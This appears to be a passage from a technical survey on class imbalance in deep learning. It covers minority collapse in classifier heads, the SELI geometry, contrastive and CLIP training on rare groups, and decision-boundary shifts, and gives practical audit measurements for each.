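Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derived an exact threshold for a variant of this model. In their version the embeddings have no negative entries, as in networks that apply ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) just before the head. Penalties on squared length replace the fixed limits. Class $k$ collapses if

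$$n_k \le N^2 \cdot \frac{K}{K-1} \cdot \lambda_W \lambda_H$$

where $\lambda_W$ is the strength of the penalty on the head's weight vectors and $\lambda_H$ that of the penalty on the embeddings. In a class this small, the training embeddings shrink to the zero vector, and the weight vector is identical to those of all other collapsed classes.

A short calculation shows where the square of $N$ comes from. Suppose two rare classes of $n$ examples differ slightly, by $\delta$ in their weight vectors and by $\varepsilon$ in their mean embeddings, in a direction that no other class uses. The loss is an average, so each example counts for $1/N$. The $n$ examples in each class widen the gap between the weight vectors at a rate of $(n/N)\,\varepsilon$, while the penalty closes it at a rate of $\lambda_W \delta$. For the embeddings, the two rates are $\delta/N$ and $\lambda_H \varepsilon$. The gaps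 can keep each other open only if

$$\frac{n}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{N} > \lambda_W \lambda_H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > N^2 \lambda_W \lambda_H$$

*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) proves that collapse occurs below this value when embeddings are allowed to have negative entries. The ReLU version differs only by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, which is 1.11 for ten classes.

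In the earlier example with 25,250 images, only classes with seven or fewer images collapse when both penalties are 0.0001. Raising both penalties to 0.0005 raises the threshold to 177 images, so all five 50-image classes collapse. Adding images from common classes also raises the threshold, because each rare image then contributes less to the average loss while the penalties stay the same. Doubling the size of the dataset this way quadruples the threshold.

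An auditor can't put a network's weight-decay setting directly into this formula, because ordinary training has no direct penalty on embeddings, and weight decay in the earlier layers limits their length only indirectly. If $\lambda_H$ equalled a typical weight decay of 0.0005, every class in a balanced ten-class dataset of 360,000 images would fall below the threshold and the network would learn nothing, yet networks routinely learn from larger datasets. The formula is more useful for showing which changes make collapse more likely. In their main experiments, Dang and colleagues checked the predicted angles and lengths in real networks, mostly far from the threshold. In one, the smallest class had 1,000 images, while the formula puts the threshold at ten or fewer.

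### What happens when regularisation vanishes

In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) studied nearly the same model with penalties that shrink towards zero and found no minority collapse at any finite imbalance ratio. This is compatible with the threshold above, which goes to zero as the penalties do. The rare vectors still move closer together, but they merge only as the ratio goes to infinity.

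The resulting arrangement is called simplex-encoded-labels interpolation, or SELI. Up to a common scale, every training example has a logit of $1 - 1/K$ for its own class and $-1/K$ for each of the others. With four classes, these are 0.75 and −0.25. Examples from rare and common classes have the same logits, so the training logits do not reveal the imbalance.

The imbalance appears in how the weight vectors and embeddings combine to produce those logits. Thrampoulidis and colleagues write the logits as a matrix with one column per training example and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength. The directions that separate rare classes from one another have fewer columns behind them, so they are weaker, and the rare weight vectors differ less along them. If half the classes are rare and the imbalance ratio is $R$, their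 formula for the angle between two rare weight vectors simplifies to

$$\cos\theta_{\text{rare}} = \frac{s - 2}{K - 2 + s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{R+1}{2}}$$

For ten classes, five of them rare, the SELI formulas give these values:

| Imbalance ratio | Angle between rare weight vectors | Angle between common weight vectors | Length of common weight vectors relative to rare | Length of rare training embeddings relative to common |
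|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96° | 96° | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 88° | 98° | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 70° | 99° | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 48° | 99° | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Under these formulas, the weight vectors of rare classes converge slowly, and the angle between them falls to 10 degrees only at a ratio of about 850,000. Rare training examples reach the same logits despite their classes' short weight vectors because their embeddings are longer, as the last column shows. A new example whose embedding points in the right direction but is shorter than theirs gets a lower score for its class.

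To test SELI, Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and MNIST. Every training set had 25,250 images, with five common and five rare classes and imbalance ratios from 1 to 100. The weight vectors and embeddings came closer to SELI than to the equal angles of neural collapse. The match was worse at a ratio of 100, mainly because of the rare classes' embeddings. They also proved that with more than two classes and imbalanced data, no penalty above zero produces SELI exactly, so some mismatch is unavoidable.

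### What to expect in an ordinary network

Ordinary networks use some weight decay, so they fall between the two theories. Thrampoulidis and colleagues concluded from Fang and colleagues' plots that collapse takes a ratio above 1,000 at a weight decay of 0.0005, but only about 100 at 0.005. Both groups used 0.0005 in their main experiments. At that setting and a ratio of 100, the weight vectors for rare classes should be shorter and have smaller angles between them, but should not merge completely. The networks in the SELI experiments fit this description, since they classified every rare training image correctly, which a fully collapsed head could not do.

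Li and colleagues found a similar gradient in CIFAR-10 with class sizes that fall gradually from the largest to the smallest, at a ratio of 100. They trained ResNet-18 with a loss that scores each class separately. The cosine between classes rose from about −0.3 among the most common to about 0.1 among the rarest, compared with −0.11 under neural collapse. This held for the mean embeddings as well as the weight vectors, so training had crowded the rare classes together in the embedding too. (*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse can also occur under contrastive losses.)

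Averaging the loss within each class before averaging over classes makes each image in a class of 50 count 100 times as much as one in a class of 5,000. The minimum of this loss provably shows neural collapse however imbalanced the data are. In experiments with this loss, cosines stayed close to their balanced values at imbalance ratios up to 100. This supports the pull-and-push explanation, because changing only the weight of each example removed the distortion.

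Imbalance can also turn a weight vector away from the mean embedding of its own class. Wang, Gao and Xie (2025), in *Space Alignment Matters*, analysed an idealised case in which the class means and the weight vectors each have perfect neural-collapse angles, but one set is rotated by an angle $\alpha$ relative to the other. When the embeddings have small random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error rate behaves like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$. The rotation reduces $\beta$ to at most $\cos^2\alpha$ times its best value, so a 30-degree rotation lowers $\beta$ by at least a quarter. They also trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and found that adding a loss term that rewarded alignment raised accuracy, while reversing the term lowered it.

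The evidence conflicts on which classes this misalignment affects most. Under SELI, with ten classes and a ratio of 100, the weight vector is 36 degrees from the class mean for rare classes and 6 degrees for common ones. Wang and colleagues measured roughly equal angles for common, medium and rare classes. Their class sizes fell gradually, while the SELI calculation uses two sizes, which may explain some of the difference. An auditor should therefore measure the angle for every class.

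### Tight training clusters, misplaced new examples

Everything so far concerns the training embeddings, and those can look excellent. In the SELI experiments, each class's training embeddings drew together around their mean at every imbalance ratio. The test images tell a different story. These are ResNet-18's error rates on the five rare CIFAR-10 classes, with the same five classes in the balanced run for comparison:

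| Imbalance ratio | Images per rare class | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 | 0% | 13.8% |
| 5 | about 840 | 0% | 41.1% |
| 10 | about 460 | 0% | 58.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 0% | 98.1% |

In the balanced run, these classes had a lower error than the 19.2% of the other five, so they are not unusually hard. The damage also depends on how varied the images are. With the same ratio of 100 and 50 images per rare class, the test error was 28.6% on FashionMNIST and 6.2% on MNIST.

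A network with millions of weights can fit 50 training images of a rare class by using details that happen to identify those images. It can then map all 50 to nearly the same point, but a new member of the class may lack those details and land near a common class instead. *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared the training and test embeddings of convolutional networks and found that the two diverge for rare classes. The paper calls this feature deviation and concludes that such networks overfit rare classes, whereas traditional methods often underfit them. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues, 2022) also found that the gap between training and test embeddings is wider for rare classes.

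The same rare class can therefore look tightly clustered in a study that measures training examples and scattered in one that measures new examples.

An experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that both the head and the embedding contribute to the high test error. They used FashionMNIST with common classes 1,000 times larger than rare ones, and repeated each rare training image up to 1,000 times per pass. More repetition widened the angles between the rare weight vectors, as the layer-peeled model predicts. With five common classes, the best repetition rate raised VGG-11's accuracy on the rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2%. But the best rate was never 1,000, which would make the classes equally large. Repetition can restore the pulls on a weight vector, but it adds no information about what other members of the class look like.

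### What to measure in one's own model

**Training accuracy by class** is the quickest check for complete minority collapse. If the classifier head correctly classifies nearly all training examples of several rare classes, their weight vectors have not merged. Low training accuracy can have other causes, such as wrong labels or too little training, so the weight vectors then need to be checked directly.

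**Angles between weight vectors.** The auditor first subtracts the average weight vector, counting each class equally, from every $w_k$. A component shared by all the vectors shifts every logit equally, so it distorts the angles without affecting predictions. The auditor then compares the average cosine over pairs of rare classes with the average over pairs of common classes and with $-1/(K-1)$. A cosine near 1 between rare classes indicates collapse, though a single close pair may only mean that the two classes look alike. Comparison with a model trained on balanced data can distinguish these cases.

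**Lengths of weight vectors.** For ten classes, half of them rare, and an imbalance ratio of 100, SELI predicts that the weight vectors of common classes will be about 2.4 times as long as those of rare classes. A much larger difference in length suggests that something else in the training contributed to it. This check does not work for heads that scale all weight vectors to the same length, as Li and colleagues' do. The SELI values also apply only when the head and the embedding were learned together, not when the head was trained on a frozen embedding.

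**The gap between training and test embeddings.** Let $c_k$ be the mean embedding of class $k$'s training examples and $s$ the cosine similarity. The gap is

$$\text{gap}_k = \underset{\text{test}}{\text{mean}}\,\bigl(1 - s(x, c_k)\bigr) - \underset{\text{training}}{\text{mean}}\,\bigl(1 - s(x, c_k)\bigr)$$

Before computing it, the auditor should subtract the average of the training class means from all the embeddings, because ReLU embeddings have no negative entries and so point in broadly similar directions. Here too, the auditor needs equal-sized subsamples of the training examples, because small classes have noisier means, which would otherwise widen their gap.

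A large gap only for rare classes suggests that the embedding has not learned what their members have in common. The auditor can then check which training class mean lies nearest to each misclassified test example. If it is the mean of the example's own class, the embedding has placed the example reasonably well and the error more likely comes from the head. Refitting the head can confirm this. If it is the mean of a common class, widening the angles between the weight vectors is unlikely to be enough to correct the error.

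## Checking what contrastive training did to rare groups

Contrastive training learns an embedding by comparing inputs, usually without class labels. It uses no linear head, so there are no class weight vectors for imbalance to distort. Group sizes can still affect the embedding, because the network is less likely to learn what distinguishes two kinds of input if training rarely compares them.

### Why group sizes matter without labels

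SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method for images, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping it and changing its colours. For a copy, or view, $u$ whose partner is $v$, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s(u,v)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(u,x_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and the sum covers every view in the batch except $u$ itself. (A batch is the set of images that the network processes in one training step.) Lowering the loss pulls $u$ towards $v$ and pushes it away from the other views, most strongly from those it already resembles. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number, and the smaller it is, the more the nearest views dominate.

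CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so a batch of 512 contains about 51 automobiles and 51 trucks. That gives the network about 2,600 automobile-truck pairs to push apart. If only 50 automobiles remain in the dataset, an average batch has 57 trucks and 0.6 automobiles, or about 32 such pairs. The loss doesn't use class labels, but the network now has about one-eightieth as many pairs per batch from which to learn to separate the two classes.

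### Rare classes move towards similar ones

Maity and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by making one class at a time rare and training ResNet-34 with SimCLR. A distance ratio below 1 means that the two classes are closer together than after training on balanced data:

| Class cut to 1% | Similar class | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Truck | 0.78 |
| Truck | Automobile | 0.83 |
| Deer | Horse | 0.85 |
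| Airplane | Ship | 0.89 |
| Ship | Airplane | 0.94 |
| Horse | Deer | 0.95 |

Airplanes and ships have little in common except a blue background, so the network probably relies partly on backgrounds when it has few examples of a class.

The missing pushes between images can't be the whole explanation. SimSiam, a related method, brings the two views of an image together without pushing other images away, yet it gave a ratio of 0.83 both for automobiles and trucks and for deer and horses.

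Pulling similar views together may also contribute. A close crop of a wheel could come from an automobile or a truck, so training also pulls those two classes together. Maity and colleagues represent this with a stochastic block model, a random graph in which each example is a node and the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. Training pulls linked examples together. As in the layer-peeled model, the optimiser can place every embedding freely, here on a sphere of radius 1.

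They proved that, as the number of examples grows, all the examples of group $k$ end up at a single point $h_k$. These points minimise

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \pi_k \sum_m q_{km}\, h_k \cdot h_m \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k \ln \sum_m \pi_m e^{h_k \cdot h_m/\tau}, \qquad q_{km} = \frac{\pi_m \alpha_{km}}{\sum_j \pi_j \alpha_{kj}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data and $\alpha_{km}$ the probability of a link between a member of group $k$ and a member of group $m$. The first term contains the pulls and the second the pushes. The quantity $q_{km}$ is the fraction of group $k$'s links that lead to group $m$, and it depends on group sizes.

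In an example with three groups, two members of the same group are linked with probability 0.8, a member of group 1 and a member of group 2 are linked with probability 0.4, and group 3 has no links to the others. If the groups are equally large, 67% of group 1's links stay within the group. If group 1 shrinks to 1% of the data and the others share the rest equally, only 4% do, so nearly all the pulls on group 1 come from group 2.

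In a simulation with three groups of 64 nodes, where only the first two had links to each other, the cosine similarity between those two groups was 0.52. It rose to 0.70 when the first group had 16 nodes and to 0.83 when it had 4. The second and third groups, both still large, moved apart until they were at opposite ends of the sphere. Solving the theorem's minimisation problem gave similar results. When the link probability between the first two groups was 0.4, their points became identical once the first group fell below about 1.6% of the data, but when it was 0.1, they stayed more than 90 degrees apart.

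Rarity therefore harms a group most when that group resembles a common one. The CIFAR-10 results for dogs, which Maity and colleagues cite as further support, are a doubtful example. Dogs suffered least from being rare, and Maity and colleagues describe them as arguably unconnected to other classes, but CIFAR-10 also contains cats, which resemble dogs. Li and colleagues offer better support for the role of group size. They proved that weighting contrastive losses by the inverse of class frequency restores the even spacing of neural collapse, though this correction requires class labels.

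### How much of the later error comes from the embedding

Two classes can move closer together without causing errors, as long as a head can still separate them. Maity and colleagues therefore used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the remainder. Here the cause is the shortage of automobiles, and the intermediate step is the embedding. They trained linear heads on frozen embeddings, using three combinations of data:

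| Embedding trained on | Head trained on | Increase in automobiles labelled as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Balanced data | (baseline) |
| 1% of automobiles | Balanced data | 6.2 points |
| 1% of automobiles | 1% of automobiles | 79.8 points |

About 8% of the extra confusion came through the embedding, and the rest came from training the head on seven or eight automobiles. The analysis leaves out the fourth combination, an imbalanced head on a balanced embedding, so any damage that requires both a poor embedding and a poor head is attributed to the head.

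The embedding's share still matters because a balanced head could not remove it. For each of the six classes in the table of distance ratios, accuracy on the rare class stayed at least 7.9 points lower than with a balanced embedding, and for deer it was 15.5 points lower. With SimSiam, the embedding alone raised the percentage of automobiles labelled as trucks by 14.5 points.

The evidence from text is weaker. Maity and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on about 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations. They used SimCSE, a contrastive method that creates two views of a text by randomly switching off different parts of the network. The embeddings of female attorneys were closer to those of female paralegals than to those of male attorneys, with a ratio of 0.94 between the two distances. The ratio was 0.95 both for female surgeons relative to female dentists and for female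 architects relative to female interior designers. Results were similar for men in occupations where they were the minority, such as a ratio of 0.97 for male nurses relative to male dentists.

The words "she" and "he" in the biographies, rather than rarity, may be bringing the embeddings of women in different occupations together. An auditor can check this by computing the same ratio for the majority, dividing the distance from male attorneys to male paralegals by the distance from male to female attorneys. If that ratio is equally low, gendered wording is a better explanation than rarity.

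A later classifier's errors also only partly matched these distances. Maity and colleagues trained a head to predict occupations, giving women and men equal weight within each occupation. Its errors didn't reflect female attorneys' closeness to paralegals. When it misclassified surgeons, it tended to label women as dentists and men as physicians, although its accuracy on surgeons was similar for both sexes. One likely reason for the mismatch is that cosine distance uses every direction in the embedding, while a head can ignore those irrelevant to occupation.

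The worst errors affected both women and men in a rare occupation. Paralegals made up 0.4% of the biographies, and the head labelled 66% of female paralegals and 61% of male paralegals as attorneys, a much more common occupation. Weighting occupations equally reduced these errors, so they came partly from the head.

### Balanced data for the classifier is not enough

Deep metric learning is a related approach that uses labels to pull examples of the same class together and push other classes away. Developers use the resulting embeddings for image search and face matching. In *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a later classifier on balanced data could repair an embedding learned from imbalanced data.

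From CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, they removed 90% of the training images of 50 randomly chosen species and added images of the others to keep the total the same. They trained ResNet-50 on this set, froze the network, and then trained classifiers on the original balanced images. They repeated the experiment with ten different selections of species, so the rare species were not systematically harder to recognise.

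With one common loss, the accuracy gap between common and rare species was 13.1 points, compared with 1.4 points when the embedding was also trained on balanced data. Other losses and sampling methods gave gaps of 13.1 to 17.9 points. The embeddings showed a gap even before a classifier was trained. An image's nearest neighbour was 16 to 21 points less likely to show the same species for rare species than for common ones, compared with about 2 points in the balanced runs. In a similar test on photographs of cars, a gap appeared even at a 40–60 split between the two sets of classes.

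These results suggest that someone who cannot retrain an embedding can still test where a performance gap comes from by freezing the embedding, training a new head on equal numbers of examples per class or group, and measuring the remaining gap on new data. If the gap disappears, it came from the old head. Any remaining gap may come from the embedding, but some groups may also be harder to classify in any embedding, since real groups are not chosen at random. Group size alone does not predict which group does worst. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, Dullerud and colleagues found the worst results for white people, the largest group.

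### Why self-supervised embeddings still lose less

Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and SimSiam train embeddings on unlabelled data. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, compared self-supervised with supervised training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They trained each embedding on balanced or imbalanced data of the same total size, then trained a head on balanced data. Imbalance reduced accuracy less for self-supervised embeddings than for supervised ones in every configuration they tried, at imbalance ratios of up to 400.

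In one CIFAR-10 experiment with five rare classes, SimSiam reached 84.3% accuracy after imbalanced training and 85.8% after balanced training. Another contrastive method, MoCo v2, produced ImageNet embeddings that, when fine-tuned on four other image collections, averaged 80.3% after imbalanced training and 80.2% after balanced training. A smaller drop from imbalance did not always mean higher accuracy, since supervised embeddings were still more accurate on the original classes when there was enough training data.

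Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method learns from the common classes. A supervised network needs only the features that separate its labels, and most of its examples have common labels. A self-supervised network also learns other variation in those examples, some of which may help with rare classes. They prove this for a toy case with three classes. The two common classes differ from each other along one direction and vary widely along a second, and the rare class differs from both along the second. Supervised training learns the first direction and little of the second, while self-supervised training learns both.

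They also built a version of CIFAR-10 to test this explanation. Each image in five common classes had a left half that determined its label and a right half from a random image. The five rare classes had ten images each, and in these the left half was blank and the informative part was on the right. After training, they froze the networks and trained new heads on 25,000 images of the rare classes. The self-supervised embedding gave 70.1% accuracy and the supervised one 44.3%. The supervised network had made little use of the right halves of the common images, which were irrelevant to their labels.

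This experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but its design made the task easier. The random right halves gave the self-supervised network thousands of examples of the kind of content that defined the rare classes, whereas a real rare group may have features that hardly occur among common examples.

The findings of Liu and colleagues are compatible with those of Maity and colleagues, who compare contrastive training on imbalanced data with the same training on balanced data, not with supervised training. An average can hide a large drop in one class. The 15.5-point drop for deer lowers average accuracy over ten classes by only about 1.6 points, close to the 1.5 points that Liu and colleagues measured for SimSiam. Liu and colleagues also found that rare classes fared worse. The training loss was 0.081 higher on new images than on training images for rare classes, but 0.035 higher for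 common ones.

### Concept frequency in image-text models

CLIP is a contrastive model trained on images and their captions. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph without further training, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the nearest. Each phrase's embedding acts as the weight vector of a class.

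In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in both the image and the caption in large training sets. Average accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of this count. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds ten points, the next ten points take 9,000 more examples, and the ten after that another 90,000.

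The trend might have arisen because common concepts are more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. To check, the researchers took a collection of 200 million training examples, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

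They then collected test images for 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet. Some of this gap may arise because many rare concepts are species that are hard to tell apart from others. The gap narrowed among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

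Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet classes depends less on how often those classes appear in the training data than a supervised classifier's does. They attribute this to CLIP comparing each image only with captions in the same batch, so a rare class is absent from most of the comparisons that would push it away in supervised training. When they trained a supervised network against a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. More descriptive captions and more data reduced CLIP's bias further.

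This protection has limits. Wen and colleagues cut some classes to a single image in a dataset of about 450,000, and CLIP trained from scratch failed on them too. CLIP did much better when it used a frozen text encoder from an existing CLIP model, which had already learned about those classes from other data.

The two studies differ mainly in what they compare. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over many concepts of similar frequency, which can show a clear trend even if individual concepts vary widely around it. Wen and colleagues correlated frequency with accuracy class by class and found a weaker relationship than in supervised models. An auditor can use a concept's frequency to decide what to test first, but not to predict its accuracy.

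Wen and colleagues also found that, in models trained on at least 400 million pairs, the classes the models failed on were well separated from most others and confused with only a few close neighbours, much like automobiles and trucks. But the text embeddings of rare classes were more spread out than those of common classes. A rare concept's text embedding can therefore have few close neighbours even when its images are hard to distinguish from those of one similar concept.

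### Rare cultures and regions

Some regions are rare in nearly all web data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined English captions that mentioned a place in three widely used image-text datasets, for 20 everyday subjects such as houses and flags. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the examples, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Spanish captions from one of the datasets, South America's share was 26.4%, so keeping only English text makes the region much rarer.

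A larger dataset gives every region more examples without changing its share. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, repeated so that each model trained on 100 billion examples in total. Going from 10 to 100 billion distinct pairs significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity, but not on standard benchmarks of mostly Western content.

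The clearest gain was in guessing where a photograph came from. With ten times more data, one model's accuracy on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A simple reading is that more data still helps with rare content after performance on common content has levelled off.

However, locating a photograph is a different skill from recognising what it shows. The largest model's error rate in naming Dollar Street objects fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces disparities, but their results support this better for regions than for incomes. On another dataset, GeoDE, the gap between regions shrank at all three model sizes, for example from 4.0 to 2.8 points in the middle one. The gap between income levels on Dollar Street stayed around 30 points, falling by about one point in two models and rising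 slightly in the third. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (April 2026) still describes global models as weak on underrepresented regions, and models specialised for one region as weak elsewhere.

How developers select data can matter as much as how much they collect. Wang and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to select 5 billion well-matched image-caption pairs, a common way to improve data quality. Compared with training on a random English sample of the same size, training on these pairs improved results on Western benchmarks but worsened them on cultural ones. They also raised the share of seven rare languages, which together made up 0.8% of the data, to 1% each. Image search improved considerably in those languages and worsened only slightly in common ones.

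## Working out how far the boundary has moved toward a rare class

After examining the embedding, an auditor can hold it fixed and examine the linear head's decision boundary. The head can perform poorly on a rare class because the class is infrequent in the training data, a few extreme training examples determine the boundary, the head overfits in a high-dimensional space, or training ignores the shape of the class. More data solves only some of these problems, so it helps to identify the cause.

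### Measuring the shift

Suppose the rare class is the one with positive scores $z = w \cdot x + b$. On examples that the head has not seen, let $m_r$ and $m_c$ be the mean scores of the rare and the common class, and $s$ the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{m_r - m_c}{s}, \qquad \text{shift} = -\frac{m_r + m_c}{2s}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, and the shift is the boundary's distance from their midpoint, counted as positive toward the rare class. If the common class has an average score of −2.5, the rare class averages −0.5 and $s$ is 1, the centres are 2 apart and the boundary has moved 1.5 toward the rare class, past its centre. With more than two classes, the same calculation works for any pair, using the difference between their logits as the score.

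### Class frequency

Suppose the common class follows a normal distribution around −1 and the rare class one around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that 95% of examples are common. At a point $x$, the rare class's density is $e^{2x}$ times that of the common class. A classifier that wants as few errors as possible should predict the rare class only where this factor outweighs the 19-to-1 difference in frequency:

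$$e^{2x} > 19, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x > \frac{\ln 19}{2} \approx 1.47$$

This boundary misclassifies 68% of the rare class and 0.7% of the common class, while a boundary at zero would misclassify 16% of each. The shifted boundary's overall error rate is 4.0%, only slightly better than the 5% from always predicting the common class.

For any two normal classes with the same spread, the boundary moves by $\ln R/\Delta$ standard deviations, where $R$ is the imbalance ratio. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, give the error rates. Without their adjustment for the number of dimensions, these are

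$$\text{rare error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\ln R}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{common error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} - \frac{\ln R}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. At a ratio of 19, the formulas give:

| Distance between centres ($\Delta$) | Shift | Rare error | Common error | Error of each class with no shift |
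|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 99.3% | 0.03% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 30% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The same imbalance therefore makes the head miss far more of the rare class when the classes overlap. Once $\ln R$ exceeds $\Delta^2/2$, the boundary passes the centre of the rare class and the head misses more than half of it. A ratio of 7.4 is enough when the centres are 2 standard deviations apart, but it takes a ratio of almost 3,000 when they are 4 apart.

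Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't move the boundary back, because its position depends on the ratio between the classes, not on the number of examples. If both classes matter equally, subtracting $\ln R$ from the common class's logit (a correction called logit adjustment) puts the boundary back at the midpoint.

### The most extreme training examples

Frequency matters less when the head can separate the training data perfectly, as it often can in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Training can then keep reducing the loss by making the weight vector longer. For an example on the correct side at distance $r$ from the boundary, the loss is roughly $e^{-r\|w\|}$. When $\|w\|$ reaches 20, an example at distance 1 contributes about 500 million times as much as one at distance 2, and having 19 times as many examples farther away makes no practical difference. Left to run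 long enough, logistic regression therefore approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. (Heads with strong weight decay or a short training run may stop well before this point, and frequency still affects them.)

In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes' closest training examples. A larger class tends to reach farther from its centre, simply because it has more draws. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.85, and the largest of 100 averages about 2.51. If the common class has 10,000 examples centred on 0 and the rare class has 100 centred on $D$, the boundary lies on average at

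$$\frac{3.85 + (D - 2.51)}{2} = \frac{D}{2} + 0.67$$

So the boundary moves 0.67 standard deviations toward the rare class. Its actual position depends on just two examples and varies by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation from one sample to the next. A single mislabelled or damaged image can also move it a long way.

In one dimension, this shift does little harm in absolute terms because the classes must be far apart to be separable. With $D = 8$, the boundary misclassifies 0.04% of new rare examples instead of 0.003%, a 14-fold increase from a very low rate.

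More data shrinks the shift only slowly. With a hundred times as many examples of both classes, the average extremes are 4.86 and 3.85 and the shift is still 0.5. Eventually, though, new examples of the two classes will overlap, so the head can no longer separate them and the frequency shift replaces this one.

The argument also depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class is uniform over an interval of length 1, the largest of 10,000 draws lies on average 0.0001 from the end and the largest of 100 lies 0.01 from it, so the boundary moves only 0.005. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves more generally that, for a broad family of distributions with a finite end point, the maximum-margin boundary stays nearly symmetric even if one class is much larger, and discarding common examples to equalise the classes brings no advantage. Discarding them does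 help when the classes are normal, because it makes the expected extremes equal.

### Overfitting in many dimensions

With hundreds of dimensions, the boundary no longer depends on just two extreme examples. The head has so many possible directions that training can find one in which many training examples lie exactly at the margin. Lyu and colleagues worked out how this affects a rare class.

They assume that the rare class centres on a vector $\mu$ and the common class on $-\mu$. Each example adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. There are $n$ training examples, and a share $\pi$ of them are rare. They study the maximum-margin head, with $w$ scaled to length 1, as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed proportion. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$. On new examples, the scores of each class follow an ordinary normal distribution:

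$$\text{rare: } N(\rho\|\mu\| + b,\ 1), \qquad \text{common: } N(-\rho\|\mu\| + b,\ 1)$$

Training scores follow the same curves, except that none fall between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the margin. Every rare example that would have scored below $\kappa$ scores exactly $\kappa$ instead, and every common example that would have scored above $-\kappa$ scores exactly $-\kappa$. The classes still overlap on new data, but the training scores don't show this because the head has fit the noise in the training examples.

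How much overlap the head can hide depends on the number of dimensions per example. If $\text{push}_i$ is the distance by which fitting the noise has moved example $i$'s score, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \text{push}_i^2 \ \le\ (1 - \rho^2)\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Lyu and colleagues describe this as an overfitting budget that both classes share. If the boundary moves toward the rare class, rare examples need larger pushes and common ones need smaller pushes. Because there are few rare examples, this widens the margin while using little of the budget. The best position is where the total push is the same for both classes. With 15% rare examples, the average push on a rare example is then 5.7 times as large as on a common one.

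In their simulation from the first section ($n$ = 10,000, $d$ = 4,000, $\pi$ = 0.15), $\mu$ had a length of 1.75. More than half of the rare training examples ended up at the margin. Solving their equations for these settings puts the figure at about 61%, compared with 18% of the common class, and shows that the rare class uses about 60% of the budget. The equations also make it possible to split the rare class's error into parts:

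| Boundary | Rare error | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin head | 25% | 3% |
| Same direction, boundary moved to the midpoint | 10% | 10% |
| Perfect direction, boundary at the midpoint | 4% | 4% |

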